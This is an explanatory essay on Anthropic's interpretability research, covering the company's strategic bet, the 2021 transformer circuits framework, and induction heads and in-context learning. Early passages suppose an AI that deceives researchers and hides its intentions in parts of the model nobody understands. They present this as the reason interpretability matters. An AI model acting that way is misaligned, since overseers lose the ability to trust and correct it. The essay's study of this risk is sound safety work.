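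Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, pointed out that AI researchers working inside a company would probably pursue only what its leaders respected. Interpretability at Anthropic easily meets that condition. Trust is a bigger problem, because if people need interpretability to find out whether an AI is deceiving them, it's awkward to rely on that AI to finish the research. They could check some of its results, for instance by disabling a component and seeing whether the model changes as predicted, but they would also have to worry about what the AI had left out.

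The founders also wanted results before the programme was finished. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview, Dario Amodei said the company looked for methods that would help with current models and also teach it something about future ones. If a later model changed suddenly, Anthropic would already have "a bunch of cached ideas" about how to respond. The bet therefore looks better than it does in the table, since even a half-finished programme would be worth something. But partial understanding helps least with deception, the danger that made interpretability seem necessary, because a deceptive model might hide its intentions in the part nobody has understood.

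Some research opportunities also disappear with time. In 2026, one commenter on Anthropic's forum post regretted that researchers hadn't worked out in detail how abilities improved from one generation of models to the next. That was easier when a new ability might be multiplying three-digit numbers. By 2026 the improvements were fuzzier and harder to measure, and the commenter suspected the work might no longer be possible.

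### The trouble with the portfolio

Several people discussing the plan on the forum worried less about interpretability than about the scaling that came with it. One commenter complained that spreading probability evenly over the scenarios gave Anthropic enough "wiggle room" to defend scaling against any argument. If someone said large models were too dangerous, the company could point to the optimistic scenario, in which they were fine. Even in the pessimistic scenario, it wanted large models so that it could produce evidence of the danger.

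The comparison with investment is also misleading, because buying shares doesn't usually reduce the value of an investor's bonds. Anthropic's projects can damage one another, since building stronger models is fairly harmless in an optimistic world but may be disastrous in a pessimistic one. The commenter would have preferred the company to stop scaling and study how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

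In its defence, Anthropic said that a nearly pessimistic scenario might call for halting AI progress. It also promised to commit soon not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. But *Core views* did not specify what evidence would make the company stop, which makes the objection hard to answer.

Scaling could also use up the time interpretability needed. In the invented example, if powerful AI arrives two years earlier than the short forecast, the chance of success falls from 0.47 to 0.17, which is as bad as starting the research four years late. The drop is steep because the invented dates are close together. Nobody knows how much one company changes the real date.

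Anthropic acknowledged the conflict and described one attempt to manage it. It had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022, but used it for safety research and did not release it until Claude's lead over publicly available models had shrunk. Some forum commenters praised this restraint. Another commenter guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Even if that guess is wrong, word of an impressive model can encourage competitors before the public can use it.

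Interpretability research may speed up AI. In 2021 Olah knew of no compelling case of this, but two years later a commenter pointed to Hyena, a Stanford design meant to handle long texts with less computation than a transformer. Its creators cited several of Anthropic's interpretability results as motivation and said progress in the field had made their work possible. Olah replied that Anthropic weighed the safety benefits of each publication against the risk of speeding up AI.

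The complaint that slow research crowded out quicker methods doesn't fit Anthropic as a whole. Olah wrote that the company's research was in some ways more invested in the optimistic scenarios, where it was easier to make a difference. His example was raising the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 30 per cent. A colleague named Andy liked to say that they had first tried the dumbest way to solve alignment, prompting, and then the second dumbest, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

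The complaint is fairer when applied to priorities within interpretability. Neel Nanda, one of the core researchers on Anthropic's 2021 transformer paper, later worked at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team there had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Neither change proves that the original choice was wrong, since a sensible planner in the invented example would also choose the slow project with 15 years left and the quick one with 4.

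### Did short timelines cause the choice?

The documents show fairly clearly that expecting powerful AI was a reason for founding Anthropic and for doing safety research early. Anthropic wrote that it was founded because AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that it was "prudent to do foundational work now". It added that many of its staff had thought very rapid progress was quite likely since scaling laws were discovered in 2019.

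Amodei's 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute doesn't show that short timelines made the founders choose interpretability over other safety research. He described the founding bet as "scaling plus safety", and interpretability was one of several things that excited different members of the team, along with policy and teaching models what people prefer. He said he worked on current models because they had recently begun to share some of the properties that worried people about future ones. That reason concerns a new research opportunity, and it would apply even if powerful AI weren't expected soon.

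*Core views* also contains no estimate of how long interpretability research would take, so Anthropic was not publicly comparing that time with a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Its main argument for interpretability, the danger of deceptive models, would be just as strong if powerful AI were thirty years away. Expecting powerful AI soon explains the founders' hurry, but their fear of hidden faults and Olah's presence better explain why they chose interpretability.

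## How did the 2021 framework take a transformer apart?

The models in Anthropic's December 2021 transformer paper were far smaller than the ones the company's founders worried about. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with zero, one and two layers, and left out the MLP layers, so the models consisted of attention heads and very little else.

Engineers express a transformer as a few very large matrix multiplications because graphics processors do those quickly. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" rewrites the equations as a larger number of simpler pieces that together give exactly the same output. This form would be "horribly inefficient" to run, but a person can study the pieces one at a time.

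Most of the models had 12 heads in each layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position in the text. Their vocabulary was about 50,000 tokens.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

The residual stream at each position starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

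At any point, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It does no computing itself. Layers can affect one another only through it, so Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel.

Reading from the stream and writing to it are both linear operations, so each amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix. Researchers can multiply one layer's write matrix and a later layer's read matrix together to calculate how strongly the earlier layer's output feeds into the later one, even if twenty others lie between them. The paper calls the results "virtual weights". They aren't stored in the model, but they can be calculated from the weights that are.

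Components can share the channel without interfering because each head works with vectors of only 64 numbers, so twelve heads could in principle write to twelve separate parts of a 768-number stream. Whatever a head writes stays there unless a later component removes it. Some heads and neurons in Anthropic's models seemed to remove information by reading it and writing its negative.

Larger models have much less spare capacity in the stream. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and they have to pass information through it to just as many neurons in the layers above. Many signals must therefore overlap, which is one form of superposition.

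The individual numbers in the residual stream have no particular meaning. If you rotated the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason for the 300th number to stand for a concept, as a neuron in an image model sometimes does. Elhage and colleagues therefore concentrated on the weights that connect components and mostly avoided interpreting the stream directly.

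### Where a head attends and what it copies

In the usual description, an attention layer joins the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. You get the same answer if you cut that matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, multiply each head's result by its own block and add up the twelve products. So each head adds to the stream independently of the other heads in its layer, and a researcher can study one head without studying the other eleven.

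A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. To process the current token, the head compares the query at that token's position (the destination) with the key at every position up to and including it (the sources). It compares them by taking a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns these attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses the weights to average the sources' values. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns the average back into a vector of 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the destination.

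Call the stream at the destination x_i and the stream at a source x_j. The attention score is the dot product of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j, which works out as x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. (The T stands for transposing, or swapping rows and columns.) The query and key matrices therefore affect the score only through their product. In the same way, the value and output matrices affect what the head writes only through theirs. This gives two matrices for each head:

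W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK is the core of the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV is the core of its OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and how it affects the output. Suppose a head attends to people's names. One OV circuit might make the same name more likely to come next, while another might make the matching pronoun more likely. The attention pattern would be identical in both cases, so you couldn't tell them apart by looking at it.

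To study the OV side alone, Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, recording every attention weight on the first and forcing the model to reuse those weights on the second. With the attention weights frozen, the output is a linear function of the tokens, which is much easier to analyse. But the frozen model doesn't show why the heads attended where they did.

### Models with no layers and one layer

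A transformer with no layers converts each token into its embedding and then directly into scores for the next token. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the "unembedding" matrix that produces the scores, the whole model is W_U W_E. It has no attention heads, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

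Now add one layer of heads. At position i, the stream starts as the embedding W_E t_i, where t_i is a list of 50,000 zeros with a single 1 marking the current token. Each head h then adds its weighted sum of what it copies from the sources. Because W_U is also linear, it can act on each part separately, and the scores for the next token are:

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

Here Σ_h and Σ_j sum over the heads and the source positions j. A^h_ij is head h's attention weight from position i to position j, W_OV^h is that head's W_OV, and t_j represents the token at position j.

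The part before the plus sign is the direct path, which is just the model with no layers. It no longer has to match the bigram statistics exactly, because the heads predict some of them too. Everything after the plus sign is one term per head. The paper writes the same thing for all positions at once:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

T is the whole model. The symbol ⊗ joins two matrices. The left one moves information between positions, and the right one transforms the vector at each position. Id is the identity matrix, which moves nothing. A^h is the matrix of head h's attention weights.

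Elhage and colleagues call this way of multiplying out "path expansion" because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. Other researchers had derived the same structure while studying what attention networks can express, but Anthropic's team used it to work out what a trained model had learned.

Including the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each head's two circuits into tables with a row and a column for every token. The full QK circuit, W_E^T W_QK W_E, gives an attention score for every pair of destination and source tokens. The full OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, shows how much attending to each source token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

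Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens in which the first can be far before the other two. For instance, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". If "lambda" appeared earlier, other heads make it more likely after a dollar sign and a backslash, as in the LaTeX typesetting code "$\lambda".

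Most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying. When a head attended to a token, it raised the probability of that token coming next, and it attended only from places where the token could plausibly fit. Some of this copying made up for the way text is split into tokens. The name "Ralph" is usually a single token that includes the space before it, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads therefore attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". A few heads attended mainly based on position, for example to the current or previous token.

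### Why "keep in mind" leads to "keep in bay"

Splitting a skip-trigram between two tables saves space but causes errors, because neither table involves all three tokens. The QK table involves the source and destination tokens, and the OV table involves the source and next tokens.

English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", and other words can come between "keep" and the preposition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both "in" and "at" attend to "keep" with a weight of 0.8, and that attending fully to "keep" would add 3 to the scores of "mind" and "bay". After "in", the score of "mind" rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, as it should. But the score of "bay" rises by the same amount, so the head also boosts "keep in bay". After "at", it gives the same boost to "keep at mind".

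An increase of 2.4 multiplies a word's probability by about 11 compared with any word whose score hasn't changed. Adjusting the attention doesn't fix the error either. If "at" attended to "keep" with a weight of only 0.4, both words would gain 1.2 after "at", and the head still wouldn't favor either one.

Other parts of the model can partly compensate. The direct path might give "mind" a higher score than "bay" after "in", since "in mind" is a common pair. If that advantage were 2 points, "mind" would remain about seven times as likely as "bay", but "bay" would still be eleven times as likely as before relative to every unaffected word. A second head could fix the error by attending to "keep" only from "in" and raising only "mind", while the original head handled "at bay". That would use up a head that could be doing something else.

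Elhage and colleagues think the shared head probably helps the model overall, but they often found errors of this kind. They didn't measure how much the errors reduce accuracy or check whether larger models make them too. The finding is still a small example of what the founders hoped interpretability could do. A researcher can use the weights to explain why a model writes "keep in bay", which could otherwise look random, and to predict the matching error, "keep at mind".

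### Testing for copying

The tables are far too big to read in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so twelve heads with two tables each have 60 billion in total. The heads' matrices have only about 2.4 million parameters in total.

The paper therefore uses a summary statistic based on eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In a full OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's scores, such as plural words. A head that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix should have about as many negative ones as positive.

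In a vocabulary of two words, attending to "cat" might add 2 to the score of "cat" and 1 to the score of "dog", while attending to "dog" would do the reverse. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive, and the head does copy. By this test, 10 of the one-layer model's 12 heads copied to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

The test can be wrong, though. Suppose attending to "cat" lowers the score of "cat" by 1 and raises that of "dog" by 4, while attending to "dog" lowers "cat" by 3 and raises "dog" by 6. The eigenvalues are 2 and 3, again both positive, but "cat" makes itself less likely. The eigenvalues add up to tokens' total effect on their own scores, here −1 + 6 = 5, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the test as strong evidence, not proof.

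In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah explained the test more clearly, after researchers had found ways to extract features from language models. A copying head turns a feature meaning "this is X" into one that makes the model output X. In 2021 the team couldn't extract such features, so it used token embeddings as a rough substitute. That works best in small models, where little processing happens between the input tokens and the output.

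### How well does this explain one layer?

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database. They know what every entry means and how the model uses it, but nobody could hold all the entries in their head.

Even this claims slightly too much, because the entries don't act independently. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others. In the "keep" example, if another earlier token has an attention score 3 points higher than that of "keep", it gets about 20 times as much attention. The weight on "keep" drops from 0.8 to about 0.05, and the boost to "mind" falls from 2.4 to about 0.14. If the new token's OV entries are close to zero, it does little except switch off the skip-trigram.

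The entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" are the same in both cases, so they can't predict the model's behaviour by themselves. A head might use this competition to ignore English phrases in computer code, for example. The paper mentions in a note that attention depends on all the sources, but describing the model as a collection of skip-trigrams makes this easy to miss. The equations remain exact, but reading large entries one by one can mislead.

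### Two layers and the composition of heads

In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms, according to whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's query, key or value.

In query composition, an earlier head changes what the later head searches for. The earlier head might record at the current position that the subject of the sentence is plural, and the later head could then search for other plural words. In key composition, an earlier head changes the information at a source position that the later head uses to find a match. If the earlier head has recorded at every position which token came just before, the later head can find the word that followed an earlier "Harry". No head in the one-layer model could do this, because its attention scores depend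 only on the two tokens being compared and their positions. Induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, rely on key composition.

A second-layer attention score is still x_i^T W_QK x_j, but each x is now an embedding plus whatever the first layer added. Multiplying this out gives one term that compares the original tokens, terms in which first-layer heads contribute to either the query or the key, and terms in which they contribute to both.

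Value composition affects what the later head copies. If one head moves information from position 5 to position 8, and a later head moves it from position 8 to position 12, the pair acts like a single head that attends from position 12 to position 5. The paper calls such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If two heads each give the previous token a weight of 0.9, the virtual head they form gives the token two places back a weight of at least 0.81.

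The number of possible virtual heads grows much faster than the number of ordinary heads. Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 ordinary heads and 144 possible virtual ones, while ten such layers contain 120 ordinary heads and 6,480 possible virtual ones, counting only pairs. In principle, large models could use virtual heads for jobs too small to justify a whole ordinary head, such as tracking whether a passage is in the past tense.

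Pairs of heads acting in sequence, which the paper calls virtual attention heads, contributed very little in the two-layer model the team studied. The researchers recorded the attention weights, froze them and ran the model with all the heads' outputs removed, so that only the direct path contributed. They saved what each head would have written in that run and added it back in the next to include the effect of individual heads. Another round added the effect of pairs. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measured how much each set of paths contributed. Because the attention weights stayed frozen at their normal values, this result doesn't show that query or key composition was unimportant.

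The team also measured composition from the weights, by multiplying an earlier head's OV matrix by the relevant matrix of a later head and checking the product's size. A bug in their software made the original diagram too simple. It showed only key composition, between one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and several induction heads in the second layer. The software had computed a different quantity, one that responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out most other composition. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it also showed two of the induction heads relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

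Composition also helps explain a dispute about attention maps, which show where a model's heads attend. Some researchers had treated these maps as explanations of a model's output, while others had argued that they were misleading. A head's map is a reasonable guide when the head acts alone, but it can be a poor one when heads compose. For example, a map of the previous-token head shows that it attends one token back, but not that several later heads depend on it.

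### What the framework left out

The biggest omission was the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the stream has d dimensions, the four attention matrices in a layer, taken across all the heads, have about 4d² parameters. An MLP layer with 4d neurons has one matrix to read from the stream and another to write to it, each with 4d² parameters, so it holds 8d² of the combined 12d². Without the MLP layers, researchers could understand less than the remaining third, because many heads take input from MLP layers or supply input to them.

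The algebra can't simply be extended to neurons. Each neuron applies a curved function to its input, so you can't multiply the matrices on either side of it into one. Elhage and colleagues could still calculate which tokens excite a neuron in a one-layer model and which outputs it makes more likely. But this helps only if the neuron responds to something recognisable. Most didn't, and the team suspected superposition was the reason. The main exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

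The equations also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer. Most of this step can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices, but the amount of rescaling varies with the input, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged these limits and called the work "very preliminary". They did see similar heads in large models, so studying the toy models was useful for understanding larger ones. But the paper's account was nearly complete only for toy models with no practical use. It offered a way to study some parts of the models people used.

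### What researchers still use

The division between QK and OV has lasted best. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, presents it as the standard way to classify heads by their roles. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) also applies it to masked diffusion language models, which, unlike the models of 2021, fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Every blank has the same embedding, so a head has to find what belongs there from the information first-layer heads have added about the neighbouring words. In the six models studied, the largest contributions to the attention scores of induction heads came from first-layer heads that supplied both the query and the key, which combines two of the forms of composition described in 2021.

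The same vocabulary now appears in work on model design. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) note that a common method of encoding position makes distance affect where a head attends (the QK circuit) but not what it copies (the OV circuit). When they made the copied information depend on distance too, the score of a model with 354 million parameters rose from 0.166 to 0.186 on a set of tasks with a few examples in the prompt. This is a modest case of interpretability helping to improve models, as Olah had expected it might. But engineers in computer vision, robotics and language modelling had already made the same change for other reasons, so the framework helped more to explain the idea than to produce it.

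Anthropic still freezes attention weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this to trace how features affect one another in much larger models, with the MLP layers replaced by a more readable substitute. The connections between features are virtual weights that run through the heads' OV circuits. The method has the same weakness as before, because it shows what information the heads move but not why they move it. On a multiple-choice question, it could show that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list of options, but not how the model chose that option.

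Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to W_QK to fill this gap. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source, whereas the 2021 paper used pairs of tokens. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found some heads that attend when two things match and others that attend when the two clash. The eigenvalue test was useful again, since the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the matching heads and mostly negative for the others. Competition between sources remains a problem, because the method doesn't automatically identify the positions that drew attention away.

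Features also reveal composition that a table of token pairs would hide. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of key composition in which a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries.

The idea that a head is a natural unit has held up less well. Luger and colleagues found one head that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. One job can also be divided among several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could draw on a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually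 needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, so studying QK and OV entirely separately may miss something. They described these results as preliminary.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) goes further and divides the attention matrices of a small model into components that needn't belong to any particular head. It still sorts them by their roles in QK and OV circuits. It leaves to later work how these components combine across layers, as virtual attention heads do.

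## What are induction heads, and do they explain learning from the prompt?

The induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This ability had made GPT-3 famous. Someone could type a few English words with their French translations, add another English word, and GPT-3 would often translate it. If one simple mechanism explained most of this, reverse engineering large models would look much more feasible. Later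 experiments have supported the account of how the heads work but weakened the proposal that they explain this kind of learning from examples.

### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a model reads the four tokens A B C A and has to predict the fifth. A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream at the current position. The residual stream at B's position then contains the information that the previous token was A, and the residual stream at C's position contains the information that it was B.

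The induction head is in a later layer. At the final A, its query matches any position with a record that the previous token was A. Only B's position has that record, so the head attends to B. This is a case of key composition. The head's OV circuit then copies B, which raises B's score as the next token.

Suppose the match gives B's position an attention score of 4, while the other three positions score 0. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. B therefore gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or 54.6 / 57.6, which is about 95 per cent of the attention. A longer text needs a stronger match to give B the same share. With 499 other positions at 0, a score of 4 would give B only about 10 per cent, and B would need a score of about 9.2 to reach 95 per cent.

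If the current token hadn't appeared before, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The procedure works whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

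Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the account in its own two-layer models, and Adam Scherlis described the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Removing a head makes predictions worse, and Redwood measured how much of that loss it could recover by replacing the head's attention scores with simple idealised ones. For the previous-token head, a rule of always attending one token back recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, the rule described above recovered about 65 per cent, and also matching on the last two tokens recovered another 10, which left about a quarter unexplained even in a tiny model.

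Models can reach the same result another way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and that a later head then shifts that position forward by one to find the token to copy.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the smallest with one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points during training. They couldn't read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score.

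"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, averaged over many texts. The score is usually negative because models predict later tokens better when they have more text to go on, and a bigger gap means the model learns more from the context. Measuring loss by position came from the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". The score covers everything a model picks up from the text, but it doesn't identify any particular skill.

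In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It went from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to about 0.4, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the large models was 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

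The team also looked at which predictions changed in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Models got much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error is good evidence for induction, since a model that was just getting better at English would not be expected to start making it.

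But the timing could have another explanation. The models might have been learning to combine heads in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, a head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

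Smeared keys mix each token's key with the previous token's, in a proportion set by training. This gives a single head the information it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. Ordinary one-layer models never show the sudden improvement in in-context learning, but one-layer models with smeared keys did, and two-layer models with them showed it earlier than usual. So making induction easier brings on in-context learning. But a large model can combine heads in many more ways, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some of these also contribute to its in-context learning.

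The most direct test was ablation, which means removing or disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. The team ablated heads in its small models more than 50,000 times. In the small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

For most of the other heads, removing the head increased the measured in-context learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a head raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.3 and the loss at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.7. The model is worse at both positions, but its measured in-context learning, which is the gap between the two losses, has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so when its general knowledge is damaged, it relies more on the context.

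### How strong was the case?

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated each one. The table gives two ratings for each type of model, first for the claim that induction heads do some of the in-context learning and then for the claim that they do most of it. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Argument | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
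| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – / – |
| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | – / – | – / – | Plausible / plausible |
| The known mechanism should help, and could generalise | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
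| Large models resemble small ones | – / – | – / – | Analogy / analogy |
| Overall | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Medium / medium |

Each overall rating is based on the strongest argument for that case, so for large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on the two appearing at the same time. This evidence was also coarser than in small models, because the team had only about 15 saved copies of each large model. The team ran no ablations on the large models because they would have taken too much compute. The paper acknowledges these limits and calls its evidence for the general hypothesis "preliminary and indirect".

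The argument about abstract tasks was based on heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also helped with translation. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the next word needed. Another head worked on a made-up puzzle with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The four types appeared in random order, so a head that ignored type would have put about 25 per cent there.

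Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads follow the same rule but match similar things instead of identical tokens. This is plausible, since a head that reads the output of earlier layers could be comparing meanings. But a few examples don't show how much of a model's in-context learning comes from these heads.

After the sudden change, the gap in loss between token 50 and token 500 was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens. GPT-3 had attracted attention because it was much better than smaller models at learning tasks from examples, so a measure that barely differs between small and large models is probably not measuring that ability.

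### A bump in the training curve

The sudden change was visible in the training curve, which plots a model's loss as it trains. The loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. During the change it briefly fell faster again, making a small bump, the only one in the curve. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new skills, such as arithmetic, hardly affect it. A visible bump therefore meant that a large share of the model's predictions had changed.

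This discovery was attractive to a company founded partly by the people who had worked out scaling laws. Olsson and colleagues compared scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates temperature and pressure without following individual particles, and they compared circuits to the particles. Physicists connected the two with statistical physics. Induction heads were the first case the team knew of in which a mechanism inside a model explained something visible in its overall loss. They might also explain why one-layer transformers, which can't form induction heads, had not followed the same scaling laws as deeper ones.

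Olah had suspected in 2021 that sudden jumps in ability reflected changes in circuits, and this was an example. Such jumps matter for safety because people have little time to prepare for a dangerous ability that appears abruptly. In-context learning is also a safety concern, because a long prompt can change how a model behaves after its developers have finished training and testing it. Some researchers had speculated that in-context learning works by "mesa-optimisation", in which a model runs its own optimisation process. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this.

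But the founders were mainly worried about abilities that appear only in larger models, and the bump came at about the same point in training for models of very different sizes. The finding also didn't let anyone predict the next sudden change. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider wrote in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that researchers understood the heads' mechanism fairly well but still didn't know exactly when or why the heads form in models trained on ordinary language.

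Some critics were unimpressed, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) joked that researchers were perhaps on track to reverse engineer "regex in LLMs". Regexes are search patterns that programmers use to find pieces of text. The joke fairly describes the simplest induction heads, but it would apply less well if induction heads did explain most of what GPT-3 could learn from a prompt.

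### Do large models learn from examples this way?

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers have since found other heads that seem to matter more for few-shot learning than induction heads do. If a prompt lists countries and their capitals, certain heads produce a vector that represents the task of naming a capital. Adding this "function vector" to a run with no examples can make the model do the task. Some of these heads are induction heads, but *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified others that did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

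Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 45 language tasks. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt to make its examples useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The top 2 per cent of function-vector heads and the top 2 per cent of induction heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others.

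In the first test, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But many heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

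The result was the opposite for the 2022 measure, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, that gap depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. So Olsson and colleagues were largely right about what they measured. They had distinguished few-shot learning from a broader kind of in-context learning, and had chosen to measure the broader kind.

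The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. They used different tasks to choose and test the heads, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction might be a stepping stone to the more powerful mechanism. If so, the sudden change reported in 2022 would still be essential to few-shot learning, even if the finished model no longer relied on induction heads.

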